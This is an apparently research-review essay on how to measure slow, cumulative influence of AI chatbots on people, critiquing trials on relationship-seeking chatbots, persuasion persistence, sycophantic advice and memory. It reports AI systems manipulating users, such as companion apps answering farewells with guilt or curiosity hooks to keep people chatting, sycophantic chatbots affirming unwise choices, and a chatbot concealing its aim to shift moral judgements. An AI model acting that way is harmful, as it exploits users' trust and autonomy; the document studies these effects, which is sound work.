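Rating sadness takes little effort, so the researchers added a test in which participants could give up a little of their own time. At the very end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered a choice between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Pay was the same either way.

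After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye. These people had rated their sadness at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 among those who left at once, which suggests the test measures something like attachment. It also measures politeness, because people are often polite to machines and some will say goodbye to a chatbot they first talked to half an hour ago.

The single-session trial gives some idea of how many goodbyes are ordinary politeness. After a month, 44% of people said goodbye, and the odds of a goodbye were 2.02 times as high as after one session. The paper describes this as "twice as likely", but those odds imply that about 28% said goodbye after a single session, so the increase was roughly 1.6 times. By this rough estimate, politeness could account for well over half of the goodbyes after a month.

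The strength of the relationship-seeking behaviour affected how often people said goodbye, but only in the month-long trial. People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm chatbot, but the rate was also raised at the coldest setting. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the average of the two warm settings with the average of the two cold ones. Some goodbyes to the coldest chatbot seem to have gone badly, since 16% of the people who said one felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

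### Why five strengths were better than two

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at +0.5 and fell at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have lived through things may put people off.

An experiment with only two groups, one talking to the unmodified model and one to the warmest version, would have underestimated how much warmth can influence people. Researchers who want to detect slow manipulation run the same risk if they maximize the influence to make it easier to detect. Participants may notice it and resist, and the measured effect would then be smaller than a subtler assistant could achieve.

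Because the researchers tested only five settings, the peak could lie anywhere between 0 and +1. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model scored +0.28, about midway between the unmodified model and the best-liked setting, so the range they tested was realistic.

### Does repetition explain the difference?

The argument that repetition matters is based on outcomes that changed in the month-long trial but not in the single-session one. Each effect below is the difference, in points out of 100, between people who used relationship-seeking chatbots and people who used distant ones.

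| Outcome | One session | Four weeks of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in future AI companionship | +1.3, not significant | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +0.9, not significant | +4.9 |
| When people answered | About a month after their only conversation | At the end of the final session |

The effects were significant after twenty conversations but not after one. Effects of the same size can easily produce that pattern, so the two results need to be compared directly. For interest in companionship, the difference is 4.5 points. Working back from the published interval and p-value gives a 95% range of about −0.1 to 9.2, which just includes no difference. This estimate is cautious because the p-value already contains a correction for multiple tests. The evidence for a difference is stronger for beliefs about consciousness, where the difference is 4.1 points and the p-value is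 about 0.03 even on the least favourable reading of the published figures.

A more serious difficulty with the bottom row of the table is that people in the longer trial answered just after talking to the chatbot, while people in the single-session trial had not talked to it for a month. One conversation may have raised interest in companionship by 5 points on the day before the effect faded, and the effect of twenty conversations might have faded too. To separate the effect of the number of conversations from that of the time since the last one, a study would have to survey both groups just after a conversation and again a month later. The goodbye test avoids this problem because everyone took it straight after a conversation.

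Another weakness is that participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials. Both groups came from the same pool and matched the UK population on age, gender and race, but people who agree to a month of daily chats may be keener on chatbots to begin with. This matters most for the goodbye rates, which compare the two groups directly. The effects in the table are more reliable because warm chatbots were randomly assigned within each trial. Keenness would distort these effects only if keen people also reacted more strongly to warmth, which is plausible but less obvious.

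These objections don't apply to the findings from within the longer trial, such as the shrinking advantage in engagement or the peak at moderate strength. Those findings are the strongest evidence that a first session can mislead.

The choice of model, Llama 3.1 70B, is another reason for caution. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so the team used a model that anyone can download, and it was much smaller than the leading systems even then. A more capable chatbot might stay interesting for longer or seem eerie at a lower setting, but the trial cannot show whether either is true.

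For studying manipulation, though, the main limitation is that these results concern attachment, not persuasion towards a goal. Attachment might make someone easier to persuade, but that is a separate claim, and *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. In that experiment, which measured changes in people's confidence in experts, warmth on its own made an assistant less persuasive. An assistant that was both warm and tailored to the user's situation was no more persuasive than a neutral one.

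Kirk and colleagues also collected data on persuasion. Every week the chatbot talked with participants about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. In the political conversations it argued for a policy, and participants rated their support before and after. The researchers left the analysis of influence for a separate paper. The data could show whether the same kind of appeal works better in week four than in week one, which is much closer to a test of slow persuasion than the attachment results are.

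### Would a longer session do?

A month-long trial is expensive, so researchers may want to know how much they could gain by lengthening a single session instead. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested whether session length changed the effect of a manipulative tactic. In the study, 1,160 US adults chatted with an AI companion called Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Jessie either replied with a polite goodbye or tried to keep them there by saying it had one more thing to tell them before they left. Participants could stay for up to ten more minutes.

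The hook kept people talking, and it worked just as well after 5 minutes as after 15. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who received it after 15 minutes stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a polite goodbye. The published statistics comparing the 5- and 15-minute chats are compatible with the longer chat making the hook up to about a quarter stronger or weaker, but not with a large change in how long people stayed.

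Relationships may still matter despite this result. The hook works through curiosity, which a stranger can provoke, and ten extra minutes does very little to build a relationship. De Freitas and colleagues point out that tactics relying on guilt or obligation might become stronger in much longer or more intimate relationships. In their earlier experiment, guilt explained none of the extra engagement, even when the chatbot begged people not to leave, as one would expect if people had not known it long enough to feel guilty.

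A short session is a realistic test of the tactic itself, a manipulative reply when the user says goodbye. An audit of six popular companion apps found that five of them replied manipulatively to an average of 37% of farewells, after only four exchanges of messages. Because apps use the tactic on new users and it works on them, researchers don't need a month-long trial to detect it.

A longer session can also show whether a persuader runs out of arguments. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) tests AI persuaders on simulated clients, with another model scoring the conversation after each of six turns. Stronger models' scores kept rising, while weaker models' scores levelled off and those models sometimes repeated themselves. The scores are evidence about argument quality, not human belief, but they suggest that a session of two or three turns could underrate a capable model.

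Making a session longer doesn't add time between conversations. The whole programme in the trial by Kirk and colleagues involved 100 to 200 minutes of talk, which would fit into an afternoon. Participants would be tired by the end, and they would not have slept between conversations, mentioned the chatbot to a friend, tried its advice at work or missed it over a weekend. They would also have had no time to forget, so a long session may overstate influence. Similarly, in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single open conversation moved opinion much further than eight weeks of hidden persuasion did.

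The trial doesn't separate the effect of more conversation from the effect of more elapsed time, because people in the month-long version had far more of both. A cleaner experiment would give two randomly chosen groups the same total minutes of conversation, one in a single day and the other over four weeks, and survey both at the same delay after their last conversation. If the results were similar, researchers could save a good deal of money by running single-day studies.

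## Measuring people again after one conversation

The cheapest way to study long-run effects is to hold one conversation and survey the participants again weeks or months later. A follow-up survey can take three minutes, while a month of daily conversations takes hours of paid time. This design can show how much of an effect persists, how quickly it fades, and whether it grows after the conversation ends, as a sleeper effect would. It can't show whether effects accumulate over repeated conversations, because each participant has only one.

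### Running the follow-up

The first day is the same as in a single-session study with a control group. The follow-up then involves five steps:

1. Fix the dates of the later waves before the study starts.
2. Ask the same questions on the same scale each time.
3. Invite everyone back, including the control group and the people who didn't change their minds.
4. Recalculate the initial effect using only the people who returned, and divide the later effect by it.
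5. Check whether people returned at similar rates in each group, and test how much the result depends on those who didn't.

Most follow-ups measure people at only one later date. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) used three. Americans discussed the legal sale of kidneys with a chatbot or, in the control group, wrote a paragraph about it. Of 632 people, 499 answered again after one week, 449 after seven weeks and 350 after eighteen. The conversations still had a detectable overall effect at eighteen weeks, but 45% of the sample had dropped out by then.

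Repeating the same questions is easy when a study measures opinions, but harder when it measures behaviour. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used the same three questions about a policy before the conversation, right after it and a month later. To follow up an experiment on charitable giving, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gave people a new £1 bonus and let them choose again how much to donate. Someone who gave generously the first time might feel they had done their share and give less the second time.

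The control group matters more at the follow-up than right after the conversation. Opinions about immigration barely move in ten minutes, but a news story can shift them by several points in a month. Without a control group, researchers would mistake that shift for a lasting effect of the conversation, or for a fading one if the news pushed the other way.

Asking people to rate their opinion right after the conversation may itself make a change last, because people who have just stated a new opinion may want to stay consistent with it. Researchers can check this by randomly assigning some people to skip that rating. If the effect a month later is smaller among those who skipped it, the rating helped preserve the change.

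Explaining a study's purpose before the follow-up can weaken the effect being measured. In *Levers*, participants read a debrief at the end of the first session, a month before the follow-up. It told them that an AI had written the messages to persuade them, and encouraged them to reflect on any change in their views. The study therefore measured how much persuasion remained after a debrief, and undisclosed influence might last longer.

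### How much remains

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the reduction was undiminished two months later. Studies of political opinion have since found that the effects of AI persuasion fade much more.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments on candidate preference in the US, Canada and Poland, and surveyed the American participants again more than a month later. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. They compared it with a three-minute video of a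 teacher making the same case and with an unrelated video.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tracked how confident 1,968 people were in their political views. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they had followed a chatbot's advice on personal matters such as health and careers. All of these studies examined persuasion or advice-taking, not manipulation in the strict sense.

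| Study and outcome | Delay | Initial effect | Share remaining | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues: conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | Belief about 20% lower | Nearly all | – |
| *Levers*: UK policies | 1 month | 8.8 and 9.0 points out of 100 | 36% and 42% | – |
| Lin and colleagues: US candidate preference | Over a month | About 2.4 points out of 100 | 26%, not significant | 84% |
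| Chen and colleagues: immigration | 5 weeks | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 57% | 66% |
| *AI Weakens*: confidence in political views | Up to 21 days | Lower confidence | Still detectable | – |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans*: UK policies | Median of 10 months | 12.9 points out of 100 | 14% | 69% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans*: donations | About 4.5 months | 21p more of a £1 bonus | Not detectable | – |
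| Luettgau and colleagues: following advice | 2–3 weeks | No earlier measurement | About 75% said they had followed it | – |

The two figures for *Levers* come from two conversations with the same model, GPT-4o. The initial effect for Lin and colleagues is the difference between people who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot and people who talked to a pro-Trump one. It is back-calculated from their published estimates.

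These studies differed in their models and topics as well as in the delay. People may hold on to a correction about a conspiracy theory better than to an argument about tax, which the next news bulletin might contradict. The 14% figure should therefore not be read as a later point on the same curve as the 57%.

Conversation doesn't seem to make persuasion last longer. Sheen expected it to, because people who have to reply to an argument think about it more actively. But in *Levers*, the effect of a conversation fell from 8.8 points to 3.2 after a month, while the effect of a static message fell from 6.1 to 3.0. The conversation's advantage therefore shrank from 2.7 points to 0.2, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.019). Chen and colleagues found nearly identical retention for the chatbot and the teacher's video, at 57% and 56%. A single-session study can thus exaggerate both the effect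 of each form of persuasion and the difference between them.

The expert-persuader study re-surveyed people who had talked to either an AI or a human persuader, such as a champion debater or a professional canvasser, and found a small lasting difference between the two. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The data don't establish that AI persuasion fades more slowly than human persuasion, because the human figure is uncertain enough that anywhere from none to about a quarter of the initial effect may have lasted.

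The researchers argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants saying what researchers want to hear. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it gives little reason to rule out politeness as the cause of some of the 11 points that disappeared.

The AI initially raised 14.7p more in donations per person than the canvassers did. Four and a half months later, the difference was 1.4p, with a 95% interval from −2.2p to 5.0p, so it was not detectable. This interval rules out that much more than a third of the AI's original lead lasted, but a modest part of it could have. The follow-up was not preregistered, meaning that the researchers had not publicly committed to its analysis in advance.

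The confidence study is a reason to measure how sure people are of their views, as well as which side they take. GPT-4 made people less sure of their political views for up to three weeks, but did not make them surer when instructed to. A survey that measured only support for a policy could miss such a change, even though people who have become unsure may be easier to persuade next time.

The advice figure can't be turned into a retention rate, because some people would have done what the chatbot suggested anyway, and others may have claimed to follow advice they had ignored. To estimate the chatbot's influence, researchers would need to know how often similar people took the same steps without the advice.

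### When random answers look like persistence

Lin and colleagues calculated persistence in two ways and got different results. The simpler way compares the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up. By that method, 26% of the 2.4-point effect on candidate preference remained. That is about 0.6 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero given the uncertainty in the estimate.

To gain statistical power, Lin and colleagues had planned a second method, which measures how well each person's change from before the conversation to just after it predicts their change from before the conversation to the follow-up. A coefficient of 1 would mean that people kept all of their initial change, and 0 that they kept none. The coefficient was 0.34 and highly significant, which they interpret as about a third of the effect persisting.

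This method can show a lasting effect even when no one was persuaded. Suppose a woman's settled opinion is 50 out of 100, but she carelessly answers 44 at the start. She then answers 50 both after the conversation and a month later. Her answers show a 6-point change that lasted the full month, although the chatbot did nothing. If each person's answers vary at random around their own fixed opinion, the expected coefficient is 0.5. Adjusting for starting opinions, as Lin and colleagues did, lowers it only slightly when people's opinions differ from one another far more than any one person's answers vary.

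Lin and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, but their simulated starting ratings contained no random error of this kind, so the problem could not appear. The size of the problem in the real data is unknown. People may repeat their answer from eight minutes earlier from memory, which would reduce the random variation between the first two ratings. Still, comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the problem, so the 26% figure is safer despite its uncertainty.

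Even that comparison can mislead when the remaining effects are small. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points compared with the pro-Trump chatbot, and the difference was still 3.0 points at the follow-up. The pro-Trump chatbot's effect on intentions to vote for Trump fell from 2.2 points to almost exactly zero. Each follow-up estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so these results don't show that only persuasion for Harris lasts.

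Lin and colleagues also checked how much the 16% of participants who didn't return could affect the result. They filled in those participants' original ratings, as if all persuasion had worn off. This lowered the second method's estimate from 34% to 25%. The assumption is deliberately harsh, and it gives a useful lower figure when researchers know nothing about the missing people, but it can't remove the bias from random answers.

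### A study that reports growth

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that a chatbot's influence grew stronger over two weeks. If so, the effects of five-minute conversations kept growing after the conversations ended. The chatbot also concealed its aim, so the study comes closer to testing manipulation than most of the others do.

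The participants were 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. They read about eight moral lapses, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same lapse again. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Two weeks later, 47 people rated all eight lapses again.

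There was therefore no separate control group. The control consisted of the same people's ratings of the lapses they had not discussed.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

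The claim that the effect grew is based on standardised effect sizes, which were larger after two weeks than on the day of the conversation. But when Teng and colleagues tested whether ratings changed between the two times, they found no significant change for either leniency (p = 0.69) or strictness (p > 0.99). Ratings in the neutral condition also fell by 0.17 points over the two weeks, the same amount as ratings after arguments for leniency. The apparent growth in leniency could be a general drift towards milder judgements.

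A subtler problem is that the chatbot was instructed to push people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way on their own, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who gives an unusually harsh 9 is likely to give a lower number next time, with or without a chatbot. The overall average in the neutral condition is a poor comparison because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would partly cancel out.

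Teng and colleagues address this in a supplementary analysis by splitting the neutral ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. On the day of the conversation, ratings moved after persuasion but not after neutral conversations with similar starting points, which is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the neutral ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, while the ratings after arguments for leniency did not. The two trends differed significantly (p = 0.033).

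Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that the gap between persuaded and comparable unpersuaded ratings narrowed, which is evidence that the effect faded rather than grew. Comparing the matched ratings from before the conversation with those at the two-week follow-up would directly estimate how much persuasion was left.

One result looks like a slow effect, but it may have been immediate. When the chatbot argued for strictness, people did not recommend significantly harsher punishments right away, but they did two weeks later (p = 0.039). Most of the increase in the average recommendation came on the day of the conversation, when it rose from 3.23 to 3.94. Two weeks later it was 4.25. With 26 people, the first measurement was too weak to rule out an immediate effect, and the later increase was not significant by itself.

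The same mistake is easy to make with Sheen's results. All four styles of argument had an effect at first, but after seven weeks, when each group had roughly 90 people, only storytelling still had a detectable effect. Showing that its effect lasts longer than the others' would require comparing the styles directly.

### From a share to a half-life

A half-life expresses retention as the time an effect takes to shrink by half. If the effect fades at a constant rate, the half-life h is

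h = t × ln 2 / (−ln R)

where t is the delay before the follow-up and R is the share remaining. In the first conversation in *Levers*, an effect of 8.80 points fell to 3.17 after a month, so R is 0.36. With t as 30 days, the half-life is 30 × 0.693 / 1.02, or about 20 days. The later effect could plausibly lie between 2.1 and 4.2 points, which gives a half-life between 15 and 28 days even if the initial effect is known exactly.

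At this rate, less than 1% of the effect would remain after five months. The expert-persuader study found 14% after a median of ten months, which by the same formula implies a half-life of about three and a half months. The studies differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but persuasion that fades quickly at first and then slowly, as belief in repeated statements does, would produce this kind of mismatch. A half-life calculated from one follow-up therefore depends heavily on when the researchers scheduled it.

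Researchers can't determine the shape of the decline from one rating right after the conversation and another a month later. Both invented histories below fit the *Levers* result.

| Time since conversation | Steady decay | Fast drop, then plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Right after | 8.8 points | 8.8 points |
| 1 week | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 1 month | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 months | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 0.0 | 3.2 |

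People might forget at the same rate throughout, or most of the effect might disappear within days and the rest become permanent. A study that stops at one month could measure the same retention in both cases.

An additional wave at either one week or three months would distinguish these two histories. The early wave is cheaper and loses fewer people. The late one is more informative about lasting influence because it measures that influence directly, rather than just helping to predict it. If the effect has both a fast-fading and a slow-fading part, researchers need at least three follow-ups to estimate the size and fading rate of each. Sheen's schedule of one, seven and eighteen weeks meets this minimum. Researchers who worry about surveying the same people repeatedly can instead randomly assign each person to one follow-up date, though they will need a larger sample.

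The shape of the decline matters a lot when people keep using an assistant. Suppose someone had such a conversation every month, and each had the same effect as the first. If the effect decayed steadily, the total change would never exceed about 14 points, but if it plateaued, each conversation would add a lasting 3.2 points until the person reached the end of the scale. Testing whether later conversations do have the same effect as the first requires a study with repeated conversations.

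## Repeating the sessions over days and weeks

Researchers have to schedule repeated sessions and survey participants along the way to learn whether later conversations add to the effect of the first. Few chatbot trials have done this, and most of those that have measured closeness, loneliness or advice-seeking, not persuasion towards a goal.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gave Americans three weeks of personal advice from chatbots that differed in how readily they agreed with the user. Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* tested five days of relationship advice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo,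 Citraro and colleagues, 2026) had Italians discuss one issue with a chatbot once a week. The table also includes the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

| Trial | People | Sessions | Topics | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 in three weeks | Chosen from 16 | Yes, with fewer surveys |
| *Tailored to you* | 992 | 5 in five days | Assigned, new each day | No |
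| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Daily for 28 days | Assigned or open, at random | No |
| Carrillo and colleagues | 770 | 4, a week apart | Assigned, the same each week | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Every weekday for four weeks | Chosen from 25 | No |

### Setting the schedule

The spacing of sessions matters because people forget between them. Suppose each conversation moves someone 2 points and half of any change fades each week. Right after the fifth conversation, the person would have moved 8.3 points if the conversations were daily, but only 3.9 if they were weekly. A daily schedule is therefore better for testing whether influence can build up at all, while a weekly one is closer to an assistant that raises a subject now and then.

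Researchers also have to decide how much control participants have over how long they use the chatbot. Fang and colleagues asked for at least five minutes a day and set no maximum. On average, participants used the expressive voice chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day and the text version for 4.4. A difference in outcomes between those groups could come from the voice or from the extra time. Adjusting for minutes doesn't separate the two, because people who choose to talk longer may differ in other ways. Ibrahim and colleagues instead kept every conversation between 7 and 20 turns.

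Letting people choose topics makes the conversations more natural, but a change over time may only mean that they discussed the topics they cared about most first. Assigned topics cause the same problem if everyone gets them in the same order. The simplest remedy is to shuffle the order for each person. To study whether one opinion keeps changing, researchers need to target that opinion in every session, but they can vary the angle, for example by discussing a pension reform's cost one week and its fairness the next.

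If the AI remembers earlier sessions, it can avoid repeating an argument that already failed, but memory also changes the treatment as the weeks pass. In *Tailored to you*, which assigned memory at random, the group with memory accepted less advice than the control group on the first day, before the chatbot had anything to remember. The researchers suspect this happened because only the personalised chatbots had instructions on how to personalise replies. A cleaner comparison would give both groups the same instructions and vary only the stored history.

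Attendance depends heavily on pay and reminders. *Tailored to you* kept each session open for 22 hours, sent three reminders, and excluded anyone who missed a day. It paid $20 an hour plus a $4 bonus, and just under 10% of the people who completed the first session did not complete all five. Ibrahim and colleagues paid about $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus, spread over the three weeks, for attending all 12 sessions. Of the participants assigned to a chatbot, 84% attended all 12. Kirk and colleagues allowed one missed session a week. Allowing absences means that participants vary more in how much they use the chatbot, but excluding people who miss a day can remove those who were tiring of it.

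### Choosing comparison groups

Participants in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues ended it slightly less lonely, but also socialised slightly less. The researchers could not attribute either change to the chatbot, because every participant used one and holidays or the change of season might have had the same effect.

A group without AI is a fair comparison only if its members answer the same surveys as everyone else. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, while the other participants also answered questions after each session and each week. A difference between the two groups could come from the chatbot or from three weeks of answering questions about one's relationships. Dropout also differed, at 10% without AI and 15.7% with it, but finishing required only two surveys without AI and 12 conversations with it.

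A neutral AI is hard to build because ordinary chatbots tend to agree with their users. Ibrahim and colleagues had a language model strip affirming language from each of the neutral chatbot's replies before the participant saw it. Otherwise they would have compared a very sycophantic chatbot with a mildly sycophantic one. They also included a challenging chatbot that questioned people's views. If they had compared the sycophantic chatbot only with the challenging one, they could not have told whether a difference came from the agreement or from the criticism.

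To measure what repetition adds, researchers need a comparison group that receives the influence only once. They need to time that session carefully to avoid the month-long gap that complicated the comparison in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. They could use two such groups, one influenced at the start of the study and the other at the end.

| Comparison group | What happens to it | What the contrast with repeated influence estimates |
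|---|---|---|
| Neutral AI | The same sessions without the influence | The effect of the influence itself |
| No AI | The same surveys on the same days | The effect of using this assistant at all |
| Influence first | One influential session, then neutral ones | What the later influential sessions added |
| Influence last | Neutral sessions, then one influential one | What the earlier influential sessions added |

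Comparing the "influence last" group with the fully treated group is the cleanest test of accumulation, because by the final survey both groups have spent the same amount of time with the assistant and have just had an influential conversation.

### Three weeks of agreement

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues tests whether repeated agreement from a chatbot changes where people look for advice. Such a change could make them easier to influence later. The sycophantic chatbot actively affirmed users' views and reasoning but was not designed to move them towards any particular view, so the trial does not test goal-directed persuasion or manipulation in the strict sense.

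The researchers recruited 1,400 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to no AI. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and kept no memory between conversations. The 16 available topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because a chatbot's agreement with these could do real damage. The effects might be smaller in everyday use, where many questions are harmless.

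Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They generally favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This is a modest effect of 0.19 standard deviations (d = 0.19). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would lean further towards AI about 55% of the time.

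This difference "emerged early and persisted", so the available evidence suggests it isn't a slow effect. It is unclear whether the shift happened in the first conversation or built up over the first week. The first weekly rating came after about four conversations, and the survey before the trial asked about AI chatbots in general rather than the one each participant would use.

People with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), though the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered this measure as exploratory, so it deserves less weight than a main outcome. The difference between the groups also doesn't show that satisfaction kept falling from week to week.

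One possible explanation is that a chatbot that always takes users' sides leaves them thinking worse of the people they argue with. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on another 1,099 people and found no increase in blame. But each person had only one conversation, so the test can't rule out resentment that forms only after several weeks of agreement.

Feeling understood by the AI is the best candidate for a slow effect. It rose slightly over the three weeks with both the neutral and the sycophantic chatbot, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that it started higher and rose more steeply with the sycophantic one. Most other ratings, including mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell a little. The analysis allowed participants to have different starting levels but assumed that everyone within a group changed at the same rate. If people change at different rates, that assumption makes a difference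 in slopes between the groups look more certain than it is.

Even this pattern may not generalise, since perceived understanding fell in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, and any of these differences might explain the opposite trends.

### Was it repeated exposure?

*Tailored to you* compared three chatbots. One had no information about the user beyond the current conversation, another received summaries of earlier sessions, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. The researchers conclude that several changes over the five days were "driven primarily by repeated exposure" rather than by personalisation.

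Closeness to the chatbot, for example, rose 0.15 points per session. It rose 0.03 points faster with memory and 0.02 points slower with the questionnaire profile, but neither difference was statistically significant. Ratings of competence and usefulness followed a similar pattern.

The second half of the conclusion rests on random assignment, and the evidence for it is reasonable but imprecise. Given the standard error on the memory result, closeness may have risen anywhere from slightly more slowly to about 60% faster than in the control group. Personalisation could have had a meaningful effect that five days were too few to reveal.

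The first half is not based on random assignment. Everyone talked to an AI five times, so the trial has no comparison group that went without those conversations. Participants' exposure to the chatbot increased from Monday to Friday, but so did their exposure to everything else about being in the study.

Changes in people's answers over days or weeks may come from the repeated surveys rather than from the AI. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, describe several ways answers can drift even when nothing else has changed. People may learn what a question is meant to measure and interpret it differently, change what they count as a high score, or become careless. In one week-long study they cite, the share of implausibly fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 surveys. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological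 and health data* likewise found that people's answers on the first day of a diary study differed from their answers a week later, although the researchers had expected no change.

These problems probably don't explain all of the rise in closeness in *Tailored to you*. Much of the evidence for them comes from studies with several surveys a day, and *Tailored to you* had one. The best-known distortion, in which people report unusually strong feelings at the first survey, would tend to lower later scores. But a gradual change in what "close" means to someone rating a chatbot could raise or lower the scores.

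The topics may also be why participants reported deeper and more intimate conversations as the week went on. The first task on the published list asks people to design an ideal future relationship, and the third asks about someone who drains their energy. If everyone worked through the list in order, the conversations might have become more intimate because the questions did.

The researchers checked whether participants' use of AI outside the trial changed the results, and it didn't. Outside use is therefore a less likely explanation, but this check doesn't separate the effect of the conversations from that of the surveys or topics.

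Comfort with human advisers, such as friends, dropped in the control and memory groups, and the researchers read this as a possible effect of the chatbot. A group without AI could have shown whether this comfort falls anyway over five days of questionnaires. But people without a chatbot can't rate how close they feel to it, so for that question researchers could randomly choose some participants to skip the surveys until the fifth session. If their fifth-session ratings matched everyone else's, repeated surveying would be an unlikely cause of the rise in closeness. Shuffling the order of topics for each participant would help separate the effects of topic from change over time.

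Both trials report d = 0.19, but the two figures aren't comparable. Ibrahim and colleagues divide the average difference between two groups by the spread between people. *Tailored to you* divides the rise in closeness per session by the much smaller variation left in a person's answers after accounting for that person's usual level and trend. Judging by the published standard errors, closeness rose by roughly 0.09 SD per session when measured against the spread between people, or a little over a third of an SD from the first session to the fifth.

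### Telling a lasting effect from a growing one

Researchers can distinguish an effect that appears early and lasts from one that grows by testing the interaction of treatment and time. In its simplest form, the analysis fits this equation:

Y = a + b·T + c·s + g·(T × s)

Y is a person's rating, T is 1 for the treated group and 0 for the comparison group, and s is the number of sessions since the first. The comparison group's average rating starts at a and changes by c per session. The treated group's average starts at a + b and changes by c + g per session. The difference between the groups at any session is therefore b + g·s.

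An early effect that lasts has a large b and a g near zero. A growing effect has a g with the same sign as the effect. c, which is what most people notice on a graph of rising scores, is not evidence that the treatment had an effect.

The ratings below are invented, use a 0–100 scale, and change at a constant rate. The last column gives a real result that resembles each pattern, though the size of the effect differs.

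| Pattern | Comparison group, first to last session | Treated group, first to last session | Average difference | Real result with a similar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and lasting | 50 to 50 | 54 to 54 | 4 | Preference for AI advice (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
| Growing | 50 to 50 | 50 to 58 | 4 | Personal details shared, with memory (*Tailored to you*) |
| Fading | 50 to 50 | 58 to 50 | 4 | Reluctance to take advice, with a questionnaire profile (*Tailored to you*) |
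| Shared trend | 50 to 58 | 50 to 58 | 0 | Closeness to the chatbot (*Tailored to you*) |

The first three patterns have the same average difference, so a study that reports only the average can't tell them apart.

In *Tailored to you*, the number of personal details people shared in their messages rose by 0.16 per session in the control group and by 0.25 in the group whose chatbot had memory (p = 0.011 for the difference). The memory group didn't report that their conversations had become more intimate than the control group's. The difference in sharing is stronger evidence of a slow effect than the rise in closeness, because the study randomly assigned who got the chatbot with memory. But it was one of many exploratory results, and the researchers didn't correct it for multiple tests.

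The effect in the fading example shrank less than the paper suggests. After the first session, people whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile scored 0.39 points below the control group on accepting advice. The researchers write that these people "caught up over time", but the gap narrowed by about 0.05 points per session, so four further sessions would close only about half of it.

A non-significant interaction doesn't prove that an effect stayed constant. The range of plausible values for g, the growth per session, is more useful, as is the total growth it implies over the study. Growth of only 0.05 points per session adds up to 3 points over 60 sessions.

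The straight line in the equation can also hide early growth. If an effect builds over three conversations and then levels off, it will appear immediate in a trial that first surveys participants after the fourth. Researchers should take ratings before and right after the first session, then decide how to space the rest. Growth models extend the approach by giving each person their own starting point and rate of change.

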